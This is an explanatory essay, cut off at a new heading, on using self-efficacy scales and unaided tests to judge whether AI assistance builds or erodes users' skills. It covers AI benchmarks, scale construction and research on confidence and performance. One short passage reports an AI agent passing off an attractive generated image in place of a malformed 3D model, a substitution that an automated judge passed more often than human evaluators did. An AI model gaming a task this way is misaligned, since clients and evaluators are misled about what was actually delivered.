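# Using self-efficacy scales to measure whether AI assistance builds or reduces user competence

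## What a task-success score leaves out

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out a specific task at a given level of difficulty. The psychologist Albert Bandura introduced the idea in 1977 and later described how to build scales for it, on which people rate how sure they are that they can do each task on a list. Teachers, doctors and sports psychologists have used such scales. A newer use is evaluating AI assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude.

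Most published scores for AI systems cover only the finished work, but an assistant's help may also change the user's skills. Someone who asks for a database query may afterwards be able to write the next one alone, or may have lost some of the skill they started with, and may be wrong about which has happened.

### What the score records

Task success means that the output produced with the AI meets the task's requirements. Evaluators usually mark each output pass or fail and report the percentage of passes. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a demanding example, with 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Each project includes a client's brief, the input files and the deliverable that a human professional made from them; the median project took the professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent, a system that uses software tools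 to work through many steps by itself, receives the brief and files and submits its own version. Three evaluators compare the two versions and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned job. The percentage of projects that pass is the "automation rate".

When the benchmark was released in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, the best rate had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026). The newest figure, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, is 41.3% for that model, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

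None of these numbers measure anything about a user, because no user takes part in the procedure. The agent works alone, and the evaluators only adopt the point of view of a client. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require interaction with the client, such as tutoring, where the whole product is a change in the other person. That choice is sensible for measuring automation, but it limits what the scores can show even about automation. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this benchmark and two similar ones and concluded that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply the automation of whole professions.

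Including a human user in the evaluation does not solve the problem if evaluators still look only at the output. A student who argued with the assistant for an hour and a student who pasted in the question and handed in the answer can both submit a passing essay. Fan (2026) makes this point about schools in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, noting that the two students' essays can be impossible to tell apart.

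### The quantities to keep apart

Fan supplies a compact notation. Let Y be the immediate output, such as the essay, the code or the answer. Let K₀ be what the person can do without the AI at the start, and K₁ what they can do without it after a period of use. The change in capability is then

ΔK = K₁ − K₀.

Measuring a user's competence before and after they use the tool (K₀ and K₁) requires testing them without it, and Fan wants that test to cover retention over time and transfer to unfamiliar problems. A high task-success score (Y) can accompany a gain, a loss or no change in competence (ΔK), so scoring Y more carefully won't reveal ΔK.

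People who use an AI have to judge its work, and that skill may differ from the skill of doing the work. They also hold beliefs about what they can do with the AI, which are distinct from their beliefs about what they can do without it. The table gives the terms for these skills and beliefs, using writing database queries as an example.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Whether the output produced with the AI meets the requirements | The query returns the right records |
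| Assisted performance | How well a person does while the AI is available | Correct queries out of ten with the assistant open |
| Unaided competence (K₀ before, K₁ after) | How well the person does the same kind of task with the AI removed | Correct queries out of ten comparable ones with the assistant closed |
| Checking competence | How well the person, without AI help, tells correct AI output from faulty output | Correct verdicts on ten AI-written queries, some of them faulty |
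| Unaided self-efficacy | Belief that one can do the task with no AI available | "I can write this query by myself" |
| With-AI self-efficacy | Belief that one can get the task done when an AI can be used | "I can get this query written with the assistant" |
| Checking self-efficacy | Belief that one can find the errors in an AI's work without AI help | "I can spot what is wrong with this query" |

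An unaided test is one that people take without AI after a period of using it. Calibration is how closely their stated confidence matches their measured performance, so assessing it requires both a confidence rating and a test score.

### Performance during practice and lasting learning

The gap between Y and ΔK existed before AI, and psychologists have long distinguished what a learner does during practice from what the learner retains. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define performance as the temporary fluctuations in behaviour or knowledge that can be measured during or just after practice. They define learning as the relatively permanent change that supports long-term retention and transfer. Their review covers experiments in which performance improved without a corresponding gain in learning, and others in which people learned without performing better during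 practice.

Learning can happen without any improvement in performance. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put rats into a maze every day for 17 days. One group got food each time it reached the goal, a second group never did, and a third got food only from the eleventh day. Until then, the third group had made as many errors as the unfed rats. Once it got food, its errors quickly dropped to about the level of the rats fed from the start. The third group had already been learning the maze before it got food, even though its error counts hadn't shown it.

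For AI assistance, the more worrying cases are those in which people perform better during practice but learn less. In a 1968 experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, people practised following a target with a joystick. Those whose movements were physically guided by another person did better than the unguided group during training and on the first short-term tests. Six weeks later, the unguided group did better, and the guided group had retained no more than a group that had only watched. Using a joystick is very different from writing an essay, so we shouldn't assume the effect would be the same size. But in both cases, outside help removes errors during practice, and the test comes after the help is gone.

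The timing of a test can also reverse its result. Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had people read a prose passage and then either reread it or try to recall it without feedback. The rereaders remembered more after five minutes, but those who had practised recall remembered more after two days and after a week. An evaluator who tested everyone only at five minutes would have recommended rereading, the worse method for longer-term recall. An unaided test given straight after a session with an AI could mislead an evaluator in the same way.

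One explanation is that people learn partly through the effort of retrieving, monitoring and correcting. If so, Fan argues, an assistant that does the effortful parts of a task by default also removes opportunities to learn. Fan treats this as a design hypothesis because experiments with AI have found both gains and losses in unaided competence.

Learners are poor judges of which study methods work. In a 2011 survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93% of the undergraduates rated studying in one block, which makes practice go well, as more effective than spreading study over time, contrary to hundreds of experiments. The survey covered study methods, not the students' own abilities, so it does not show that smooth work with an AI inflates self-efficacy. But it is a reason to measure belief separately from skill and to expect that the two will sometimes differ.

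### Two users with the same success score

In an invented example, Ines and Paul start using an AI assistant to write database queries. Beforehand, each rates their confidence in writing queries without AI from 0 to 100 and takes an unaided test marked out of 100. They work with the assistant for a month, and every query they hand in is correct. Then they lose access to the assistant, repeat the rating, and take a second test of equal difficulty.

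| | Task success with AI | Unaided self-efficacy | Unaided test | ΔK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 100% | 40 → 60 | 40 → 60 | +20 |
| Paul | 100% | 40 → 80 | 40 → 30 | −10 |

Ines and Paul have identical task-success scores, but tests show that Ines can do more than before and Paul can do less. Confidence scores alone would also be misleading, because Paul's rose by 40 points and Ines's by only 20.

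The tests alone would not show that Paul has become overconfident. His confidence is now 50 points above his score, whereas the two matched a month ago. Ines's confidence has changed in line with her ability. Someone who knows they have lost some skill can ask a colleague or go back to practising. Paul sees no reason to do either, and may well volunteer for a query he would have declined at the start.

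A confidence rating of 60 and a test score of 60 are comparable only if both cover the same tasks at the same difficulty. The assistant also may not have caused a fall from 40 to 30, since Paul might have forgotten as much in a month without any AI. An evaluation therefore needs a comparison group as well as a baseline.

### How evaluation came to include the user

In 2022, when language models mostly completed text, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues proposed an early framework for broader evaluation, called HALIE, in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*. It lets evaluators choose whether to assess the final output or the whole process, including the user's queries and edits; whether to use a third party's judgement or the user's; and whether to measure quality, such as accuracy, or preference, such as enjoyment. An ordinary benchmark covers one of the eight possible combinations, a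 third party's judgement of the quality of the final output.

The team tested the framework on five tasks, from crossword puzzles to inventing metaphors, with four models of the time, and collected 1,015 records of interaction. Models that scored better without a user did not always get better results with one. In some cases, the model that ranked last on its own did as well as the others or better when people worked with it. HALIE brought the user's experience into the evaluation, but its metrics describe the session, and a person can find a tool easy, helpful and enjoyable without learning anything from it.

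*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) also tested people without the AI. It took 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice benchmark, and measured the accuracy of the user alone, the AI alone, and the user in conversation with the AI on each question. The main study recruited 650 people online and paid them a bonus for each correct answer. Participants answered three questions by themselves and nine with a chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Half of them tried each of the nine on their own first, while the rest could go straight to the chatbot.

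The AI's solo accuracy poorly predicted how well people did with its help. Even when the models were tested alone with free-text answers, the more realistic method, their accuracy differed from the joint accuracy by 10 percentage points on average. Across individual questions, the correlation between the two was about 0.45, while the researchers would have expected at least 0.88 if both came from the same distribution. Predictions of how much a user would gain from the AI were even weaker, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.27.

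More surprisingly, GPT-4o's lead over Llama shrank when people used the models. It fell from an average of 25 points when the models worked alone to 9 among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among those who had tried the question first. Chang and colleagues attribute this to two user habits. Users leave out information that a benchmark prompt would include, which lowers a strong model's accuracy. They also sometimes notice faulty reasoning, which helped Llama more because its reasoning was faulty more often. Users' ability to check answers therefore affected the joint score, although the study didn't test that ability separately.

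ChatBench also comes close to measuring self-efficacy, since participants reported how confident they were about approaching each problem before they attempted it. But it lacks K₁, because it didn't retest participants alone on the kind of question they had worked through with the chatbot. Their solo answers serve as a baseline for the value the AI adds. The study can show that a user got more right with GPT-4o than without it, but not whether that user would do better or worse alone the next day.

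### Better models, and users who only want the output

As models improve, a successful output becomes weaker evidence about the person who delivered it. When the best AI agent passed on 2.5% of projects in the Remote Labor Index, a freelancer who used an agent and delivered an acceptable project had very probably done much of the work. With a pass rate of 41.3%, that inference is much less certain. If the AI could complete every project by itself, every user would pass, and the score would no longer depend on anything about the user.

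ChatBench provides some evidence that the limit is further off than models' scores when working alone suggest. On the mathematics questions, people working with GPT-4o did significantly worse than GPT-4o alone, so the user still affected the result even with a strong model. But GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and the accuracy of newer models may drop less when a request is vague. It still seems right that models are approaching the limit, though how quickly is uncertain.

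For many tasks, the output is all the user wants. A client who commissions a drawing of a ring does not want to learn computer-aided design, and a negative ΔK in that skill would be no loss to them. Usage data give this point some support. Fan reports that the most common kind of interaction on one large assistant platform, at 32.6%, is directive, meaning that the user delegates a task and receives a result. Many users are skilled professionals, who may be applying skills they already have. But about one in eight conversations on the same platform concerns coursework, where an essay matters mainly for what the student learns by writing it. Evaluators also cannot sort people into learners and non-learners, because Fan's distinction applies to a person in a particular domain. An experienced programmer who picks up an unfamiliar library is a learner again while learning it.

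An evaluation can leave out unaided competence when the client wants only the output, but it must still cover the client's ability to check that output, unless somebody else does the checking. One Remote Labor Index project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture should have been based on was crude and malformed. The Center for AI Safety explains that catching the substitution required opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry. An automated judge built by the Center passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators, who did open the files, passed 6.3%.

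## How a self-efficacy scale is built and scored

Ines and Paul, the two invented users of a database assistant, each gave a single number for their confidence in writing queries. That number doesn't show which queries they had in mind. Ines may have pictured a simple lookup, and Paul a query that joins five tables. A self-efficacy scale reduces this ambiguity by listing specific tasks that range from easy to hard. Bandura set out the method in a book chapter, "Guide for Constructing Self-Efficacy Scales" (2006), which Imperial College London draws on in its advice about measuring students' self-efficacy.

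### Choosing and wording the tasks

According to Bandura, whoever writes a self-efficacy scale first has to work out what success in the activity depends on, because ratings of irrelevant abilities will predict little. Managing one's weight, one of his examples, depends on which foods people buy, how much they eat and how much they exercise, so a scale about resisting second helpings would cover only part of it.

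The tasks then need to differ in difficulty. Almost anyone can exercise on a free, sunny afternoon, so Bandura's exercise scale asks people to rate their confidence that they could keep to their routine when they are tired, busy at work or facing bad weather. He recommends using interviews or open questionnaires beforehand to find out which obstacles people face. A scale can also make the task itself harder by requiring more effort, accuracy or ingenuity. *Self-Efficacy*, a review by the US National Cancer Institute, combines both approaches in an item about running for half an hour without stopping, "even uphill".

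Each item should describe what the person can do rather than what they will do, because "will" expresses an intention, not a judgement of capability. A skilled accountant may not intend to check a friend's tax return, and a "will" item would record that as low self-efficacy. Bandura also has people judge what they can do now, since many people could do a great deal after a year of practice.

Imperial College London adds some rules from general survey research. It prefers questions ("How confident are you that you can...?") to statements that people agree or disagree with, because the statements take more effort to answer. It also advises against negative wording and against putting two abilities into one item, since someone who can draw a chart but can't interpret it has no good answer to a question about both.

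Respondents rate how confident they are that they can do each task from 0 to 100, usually in steps of ten. The guide labels 0 "cannot do", 50 "moderately certain can do" and 100 "highly certain can do". The scale has no negative numbers because 0 already means complete inability.

Before the real items, people complete a practice item, rating how certain they are that they could lift objects of increasing weight, from 10 pounds to 300. Most people's ratings should start near 100 and end near 0. If someone's ratings rise with the weight, they have probably misread the form, and the researcher can explain it again. The researcher scores the scale by averaging the ratings on the real items.

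### A six-item scale for analysing a spreadsheet

Suppose an evaluator wants to measure self-efficacy for analysing a spreadsheet. Much of this work is selecting records, calculating, summarising, combining tables, cleaning up messy entries and tracing errors, so the scale could have one item for each. The introduction could read: "This workbook holds 2,000 rows of a shop's sales. How certain are you that you can do each of the following right now?" The right-hand column of the table shows the answers of Nadia, an invented office worker.

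| Task | Nadia's rating (0–100) |
|---|---|
| 1. Show only the sales from one region | 100 |
| 2. Write a formula for the total revenue from one product | 90 |
| 3. Build a table of revenue by region and month | 80 |
| 4. Add each product's cost from a second sheet by matching product codes | 60 |
| 5. Get correct totals when staff have typed product names in several different ways | 40 |
| 6. Find the faulty formula in a colleague's ten-sheet workbook | 20 |
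| **Mean** | **65** |

Six items should be enough for an activity this narrow. The National Cancer Institute notes that health researchers often use four items or even one to predict a specific behaviour, and that careful wording matters more than length. The order of difficulty is a guess until users have tried the scale. The items also don't specify what help is allowed, which is a serious gap when an AI assistant is available.

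### Level, strength and generality

Bandura distinguishes three ways people's self-efficacy can differ. Level is how difficult a task people believe they can manage. Strength is how certain they are. Generality is how far their confidence extends to other activities and situations.

Nadia's mean of 65 is a measure of strength. To find her level, the evaluator needs a cut-off for what counts as believing she can do a task. With a cut-off of 50, her level is four, because she rates the first four tasks at 50 or more and the last two below it. (In an older format, people first marked the tasks they could do and then rated only those. Bandura considers a single rating for every task easier to use and about as informative.)

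Two people can have the same strength score but different levels. Nadia's colleague Tom rates the first three tasks at 70 and the last three at 60. His mean is also 65, but with a cut-off of 50 his level is six. With a cut-off of 70, both have a level of three. So an evaluator should fix the cut-off before seeing the data, and publish the ratings for each task along with the mean.

Many scales don't measure level, because their items describe skills without specifying how difficult the task is. The mathematics instrument in *Level, strength, and facet-specific self-efficacy in mathematics test performance* (2017) combines particular skills with perceived task difficulty and the strength of students' expectations. The paper presents this as an advance on earlier measures.

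Measuring generality requires more than one scale. If Nadia scored 65 for spreadsheets, 60 for presenting charts and 15 for writing database queries, her confidence would extend to presenting data but not to a more technical way of retrieving it. The separate scores are more useful for assessing an assistant than their average.

### Trying the items out

Bandura advises testing the items on a trial group and discarding any that nearly everyone answers in the same way. An item that everyone rates near 100 can't distinguish a confident person from an unconfident one. It also makes changes harder to detect. Suppose users rate the first three spreadsheet tasks at 100 before they try a new tool. If the tool then raises their ratings of the other three tasks by 20 points each, the mean of all six rises by only 10 points. Ratings of the three easy tasks can't rise, although they could still fall.

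Bandura recommends making such items harder. For example, "Show only the sales from one region" might become "Show only the sales that fall in the top tenth for their region". Complete beginners are likely to cause the opposite problem by all answering 0, so their scale needs easier tasks.

The trial also shows whether the items belong together. Researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people respond across the items. When the items have similar spread, it is approximately

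α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items. If r is 0.4, three items give an alpha of 0.67, six give 0.80 and ten give 0.87. Bandura recommends rewriting or dropping items that correlate poorly with the rest, and adding items if the scale is very short. A high alpha is only evidence of consistency. Six near-copies of one question would produce an excellent alpha and cover almost nothing of the domain.

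Factor analysis, a method for finding groups of items that people tend to answer alike, can show that one scale covers two kinds of confidence. Pajares, Hartley and Valiante (2003), in *Formatos de Respuesta en la Evaluación de la Autoeficacia para la Escritura*, found this when 497 American pupils aged 11 to 14 rated their confidence in ten writing tasks. Five tasks, such as spelling and punctuation, formed one group, and five about composing paragraphs and whole texts formed another. The two groups correlated at about 0.65, so pupils who were confident about spelling tended to be confident about composition too. In the spreadsheet scale, items on cleaning and error-finding might form a separate group from items on writing formulas. If so, the evaluator should report two scores, since a tool could raise one and lower the other.

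People may also give answers that make them look good. To limit this, Bandura recommends letting respondents answer in private, identifying them by a code number, telling them their answers are confidential, and giving the form a bland title such as "Appraisal Inventory" instead of "Self-Efficacy Scale". These steps seem particularly important at work, where an employee whose manager will read the ratings has a reason to inflate them. They don't prevent honest misjudgement like Paul's, which only a test can reveal.

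### Self-esteem, outcome expectations and general confidence

Self-esteem is a judgement of one's worth as a person. Nadia can be certain she would never find the faulty formula yet still think no less of herself, particularly if spreadsheets are a minor part of her job. Someone who is excellent with spreadsheets may also have low self-esteem for unrelated reasons.

An outcome expectation is a belief about what will follow from doing something. "I can get the totals right" expresses self-efficacy, while "if I get the totals right, my manager will trust the report" expresses an outcome expectation. Someone may hold the first belief without the second, and decide that the work isn't worth doing. The two can also relate differently to behaviour. In one study that the National Cancer Institute reviewed, the diets of women aged 65 or older were related to their self-efficacy for eating well but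 not to the outcomes they expected.

General confidence is harder to separate from self-efficacy, because some psychologists measure it as "general self-efficacy", meaning a person's belief that they can cope with new tasks and setbacks in most areas of life. Ralf Schwarzer and Matthias Jerusalem first developed the widely used General Self-Efficacy Scale in German in 1979. A typical item is "I can usually handle whatever comes my way." Gilad Chen, Stanley Gully and Dov Eden published the shorter New General Self-Efficacy Scale in 2001, and UC San Diego reproduces its eight items and scoring rules.

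| | Spreadsheet scale | General Self-Efficacy Scale | New General Self-Efficacy Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Answers | 0 to 100 | 1 ("not at all true") to 4 ("exactly true") | 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree") |
| Score | Mean, 0 to 100 | Sum, 10 to 40 | Mean, 1 to 5 |
| Subject of a typical item | Matching product codes across two sheets | Finding solutions when in trouble | Overcoming many challenges |

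Neither general scale follows Bandura's method. The items name no particular task and are not graded by difficulty. Several items in the newer scale concern what people "will" accomplish rather than what they "can". In one of that scale's items, respondents compare themselves with other people, so their answers also depend on how capable they think other people are.

General self-efficacy scores also overlap with self-esteem. In *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About the Self-Efficacy Scale*, Schwarzer (2005) reports correlations between the two of 0.51 for men and 0.59 for women in a sample of 908 East German migrants, which means they share about a quarter to a third of their variance. General self-efficacy is therefore distinct from self-esteem, but less clearly so than a belief about a specific task, such as matching product codes.

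### Why one session should barely change a general score

Suppose Nadia spends an afternoon with a new spreadsheet tool and afterwards feels much more certain that she can do tasks 4, 5 and 6. Her score on the spreadsheet scale should rise, but her general self-efficacy score should hardly change, because she has learned almost nothing about how she copes with opposition, surprises or trouble in the rest of her life.

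*General Self-Efficacy Short Scale-3 (GSE-3)*, which documents a three-item measure from the German social science institute GESIS, describes general self-efficacy as a broad and mainly stable personality trait. One explanation it mentions is that people form this belief by averaging their past successes. As a rough illustration, if a person gave equal weight to 200 past experiences, one more could shift the average by at most about half a percent of the scale. Real memories don't carry equal weight, and a dramatic success may count for far more than a routine one, such as an afternoon of spreadsheet work.

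The scoring is also coarse. In a sample of 1,594 American adults that Schwarzer reports, the average score on the General Self-Efficacy Scale was 29.5, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 5.1. If the afternoon led Nadia to answer one of the ten items one step higher, her score would rise by one point, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which a small study could easily miss.

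In *The General Self-Efficacy Scale (GSE)*, Schwarzer and Jerusalem list as a weakness that the scale does not measure specific changes in behaviour, and they say that most studies need to add items about the activity in question. To predict a particular behaviour, Schwarzer recommends a specific scale, with items stating "I am certain that I can do" a particular thing even if a particular obstacle arises.

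An unchanged general score after a trial of a tool is not evidence that the tool had no effect on users' confidence. A large increase would be suspicious, and the evaluator should consider whether users were in a better mood or wanted to please the people running the trial. General scores may still be useful at the start of a study. *The Evolving Relationship Between General and Specific Computer Self-Efficacy* presents a theory of software training in which general confidence with computers strongly predicts later confidence in specific computing tasks. If that is right, an evaluator comparing two groups should check that they start with similar general confidence.

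### How many answers to offer

Bandura prefers a scale from 0 to 100 because shorter scales lose information. People tend to avoid the extreme answers, so if a scale has only a few options, they may use just one or two of them. People who choose the same option might also have given different answers if the scale had intermediate steps.

Pajares and colleagues tested this in a study of writing, first published in English in 2001 and then in Spanish. Pupils rated the same ten tasks twice, once from 0 to 100 and once on a Likert scale (a short row of numbered answers) from 1 to 6. Half the pupils began with each scale. Several pages of other questions separated the two, and pupils could not turn back to see their earlier answers.

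The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.81 and were about equally consistent, but the 0-to-100 ratings predicted school performance better. The six-point ratings alone explained 11% of the variation in pupils' grades in language classes, and adding the 0-to-100 ratings raised this to 18%. Adding the six-point ratings to the 0-to-100 ratings brought no significant improvement. The pattern was the same for teachers' assessments of the pupils' writing, where the figure rose from 15% to 21%.

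The researchers also compared two models that included other predictors, such as anxiety about writing. The model with the 0-to-100 ratings explained 23% of the variation in grades, compared with 19% for the one with six-point ratings. This comparison is a little unfair to the six-point format because the other attitude questionnaires also used six points, so a pupil's habits in answering six-point questions would make those ratings overlap more with the other predictors. The comparison without other predictors doesn't have this problem, but it comes from a single school and didn't include a five-point scale.

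Self-efficacy scales may offer more answers than people really use. *Optimizing Rating Scales for Self-Efficacy (and Other) Research* (Smith, Wakely and colleagues, 2003) applied Rasch analysis, a statistical method that can check whether each higher answer reflects distinctly more confidence. In the study, 330 fourth- and fifth-grade pupils completed a writing self-efficacy scale with ten possible answers, but four categories represented their responses better. A four-point version then worked as expected with 668 more pupils. *Assessing Mathematics Self-Efficacy* (Toland and Usher, 2016) also arrived at four categories with 1,913 middle-school pupils, whether they had answered on a 101-point or a six-point scale.

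These results don't rule out that the longer scale predicts better. A pupil may have no stable reason for answering 70 instead of 80, but over ten items the finer answers may add up to a slightly better estimate. But all three studies involved children, and adults who work with percentages every day may make finer distinctions.

Imperial College London recommends five options because, it says, people given many tend to cluster their answers in about four. It accepts that a 0-to-100 scale allows finer analysis, but doubts that the extra detail means much with a single class or small cohort, or when many things besides the intervention could have changed the ratings. For checking the scale itself, the Rasch specialist John Michael Linacre's *Guidelines for Rating Scales and Andrich Thresholds* suggests at least ten responses in every answer category. Sixty users spread evenly would give twelve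 responses per option on a five-option scale, but only five or six per option on a scale with eleven steps from 0 to 100.

An evaluator should use the same response format throughout a study. *Influence of Response-Option Combinations when Measuring Sense of Efficacy for Teaching* (Trevethan and Ma, 2021) reports a study in which two similar groups of about 40 trainee teachers in China answered the same twelve questions. One group had seven options with labels on every other one, and the second had nine with labels only at the ends. The first time they answered, about 50% of answers in the seven-option group were above the midpoint, compared with 71% in the nine-option group. The formats differed in both labels and number of options, so it isn't clear which caused the gap. An evaluator who switched from the seven-option form to the nine-option form between two sessions could mistake the difference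 for a gain in confidence.

Converting scores between formats is also risky. Pajares and colleagues concluded that neither of their formats inflated confidence, because the short scale's average of 4.4 out of 6 converts to about 73 out of 100, close to the longer scale's average of 75. But the short scale began at 1. If 1 corresponds to 0 and 6 to 100, then 4.4 corresponds to 68, and the gap grows from two points to seven.

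Five options would record Nadia's confidence in less detail. Suppose the options stand for 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and she always picks the nearest. Her mean becomes 67, almost the same as before. If she then becomes 10 points more certain of every task except the first, which is already at 100, her mean rises by 8 points in either format. But five of her six ratings go up on the 0-to-100 scale, and only two go up with five options. Five options are therefore reasonable for comparing groups' average confidence, especially in a short survey, but a 0-to-100 scale is better for following one person's confidence task by task.

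## What a self-efficacy score predicts about behaviour and performance

Nadia's average of 65 on the spreadsheet scale is worth collecting only if it helps predict something, such as how well she will analyse the next workbook, how long she will keep trying when a formula fails, or whether she will attempt the job at all. Psychologists have tested such predictions in hundreds of studies. People with higher self-efficacy tend to perform better and persist longer, but researchers have disagreed since at least 2001 about how much of this difference the belief causes.

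### The average link with performance and persistence

*Self-Efficacy and Work-Related Performance* (Stajkovic and Luthans, 1998) combined 114 studies with 21,616 participants. The average correlation between self-efficacy and performance at work was 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations differed significantly from study to study, so the average may not hold for a particular task.

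In sport, a meta-analysis of 45 studies of athletes found the same average, 0.38 (cited in Cinks and Austers, 2021). In education, Karen Multon, Steven Brown and Robert Lent reported in 1991 that self-efficacy was positively related to students' performance and persistence. Robbins and colleagues (2004) later pooled studies of college students and estimated correlations of 0.50 between academic self-efficacy and grades, and 0.36 between academic self-efficacy and staying in college. Their analysis also included other attitudes and study skills. Together with self-efficacy, these improved the predictions even after the researchers allowed for family background, test scores and school grades, so they captured more than earlier success at school.

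Some evidence on persistence comes from people giving up smoking. In a study described by the National Cancer Institute, people who had just quit rated their self-efficacy every day for 25 days. Those who never lapsed were more confident than those who lapsed at some point, even on days when neither group smoked. Among those who lapsed, confidence afterwards predicted who would go back to smoking. The ratings therefore distinguished between people who were behaving the same way that day, but they may have reflected something else, such as how strongly each person craved a cigarette.

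### What a correlation of 0.38 says about one person

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two measures have in common. For a correlation of 0.38 this is about 14%, so about 86% of the variation in performance is unrelated to differences in self-efficacy.

Suppose that scores on a spreadsheet test average 60 with a standard deviation of 15, that both scores and confidence follow a bell curve, and that they correlate at 0.38. Someone whose confidence is one standard deviation above average should then score about

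60 + 0.38 × 15 ≈ 66.

But people with that level of confidence would still differ widely. Their scores would have a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.38²), or about 14, so roughly two-thirds of them would score between 52 and 80. Without the confidence rating, an evaluator would expect two-thirds to score between 45 and 75, so the rating raises the estimate by six points but hardly narrows the range.

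On the same assumptions, if an evaluator picked two people at random, the more confident one would do better on the test about 62% of the time. This link is useful for describing a large group but far too weak for deciding whether Nadia can be trusted with the company's accounts.

A correlation also does not reveal overconfidence that everyone shares. If all the users of an assistant rated themselves 30 points higher but their skills stayed the same, the correlation would not change. To detect that shift, researchers have to measure calibration by comparing the ratings directly with test scores.

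Finally, these meta-analyses mostly compare different people. They show that confident people tend to outperform unconfident people, but that doesn't establish whether Nadia would do better work if a new tool raised her own rating from 65 to 75.

### The dispute over cause

In Bandura's theory, people who believe they can do something set themselves harder goals, try harder and give up less easily. *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency* (Bandura, 1982) reviewed experiments in which people performed better the more their self-efficacy had risen. How well such experiments isolate the effect of belief depends on how the researchers raised it. Practice, for example, builds skill as well as confidence, so better performance after practice may not be due to belief alone.

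Jeffrey Vancouver, a psychologist at Ohio University, expected high self-efficacy to reduce effort in some situations. He works with control theory, in which people act to close the gap between where they are and where they want to be. Someone who feels capable may think the gap is nearly closed and ease off.

*Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance* (Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues, 2002) used Mastermind, a game in which the player works out a hidden pattern of colours using feedback from the computer after each guess. In the first study, the researchers raised the self-efficacy of some of the 87 undergraduates by making them appear to have solved a game unusually quickly. Those students did worse in the next game. In the second study, 104 undergraduates rated their self-efficacy between games. When they were more confident, they made more logical errors,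 meaning guesses that earlier feedback had ruled out.

*When self-efficacy negatively relates to motivation and performance in a learning context* (Vancouver and Kendall, 2006) reports the same pattern with real exams. The study followed 63 undergraduates through five exams. About two days before each one, students stated the grade they thought they could get if they took it immediately and how long they planned to study. When students felt better prepared than usual, they planned to study less and did worse on the exam. Across the class, however, more confident students got better grades.

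Both findings can be true of the same data. Here are invented results for two students, Lena and Omar:

| | Exam 1 | Exam 2 | Exam 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena's confidence | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Lena's score | 85 | 80 | 75 |
| Omar's confidence | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Omar's score | 45 | 40 | 35 |

Lena is always more confident than Omar and always scores higher, so comparing them gives a positive correlation between confidence and performance. But each of them does worse as their own confidence rises. A researcher who tested each student only once would miss this decline.

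Bandura and Edwin Locke replied in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003). They cited nine meta-analyses showing that higher self-efficacy is associated with better performance. They argued that control theory describes only half of motivation, because people close gaps between their performance and their goals but also create new gaps by choosing harder goals. They also objected that Mastermind is largely a guessing game, so beliefs about one's ability can have little effect on performance.

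The objection about guessing seems weak. In *Response to Bandura*, Vancouver points out that players' average self-efficacy correlated with their average performance at 0.54, which could hardly happen if the game were pure luck. The nine meta-analyses also don't properly answer a claim about changes within one person, to the extent that they compare different people. Bandura's criticism that the exam study measured self-efficacy with a single question is stronger. Vancouver would have preferred several questions, but had dropped a longer scale because it confused some students. When asked how sure they were of reaching a low grade, a few gave low ratings because they expected to do much better.

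### Past success explains much of the link

If the studies each side favours don't resolve the disagreement, a better test is to combine many studies that measured the same people repeatedly. Sitzmann and Yeo (2013) did this in *A Meta‐Analytic Investigation of the Within‐Person Self‐Efficacy Domain*, examining whether self-efficacy predicts a person's next performance and whether performance predicts the person's next self-efficacy rating.

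| Within the same person | Average correlation | After allowing for a steady trend |
|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy and later performance | 0.23 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Past performance and later self-efficacy | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The trend matters because people usually improve with practice and become more confident as they do. If Nadia practised for five weeks, her test scores might go from 40 to 80 and her confidence ratings from 45 to 85. The two would correlate almost perfectly, even if her confidence had not improved her scores. Allowing for the trend means checking whether she scored higher than the trend predicted after weeks when she had felt more confident than it predicted. On average, people scored barely higher after such weeks.

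This adjustment could hide a real effect. If Nadia improved steadily because confidence made her practise more every week, removing the trend would also remove part of the effect of her confidence. But the link from past performance to later self-efficacy remained after the same adjustment. It was also stronger than the link from self-efficacy to later performance, even under the conditions most favourable to self-efficacy, where the correlation for that second link reached 0.33.

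Individual studies show a similar pattern, though not all of them link higher self-efficacy to worse performance. *Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation* (2006) covers one study of classroom exams and one of a computerised learning task. In both, good performance raised people's later self-efficacy, but higher self-efficacy did not lead to better performance. Yeo and Neal's *An examination of the dynamic relationship between self-efficacy and performance* (2006) found that people practising a simulated air traffic control task tended to perform worse when their self-efficacy was higher than when it was lower.

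An evaluator should treat a rise in self-efficacy mainly as a sign that users feel they have been succeeding, and only as weak evidence that their next piece of work will be better. This distinction matters particularly when an AI assistant produced some of the success.

### When confident people try less

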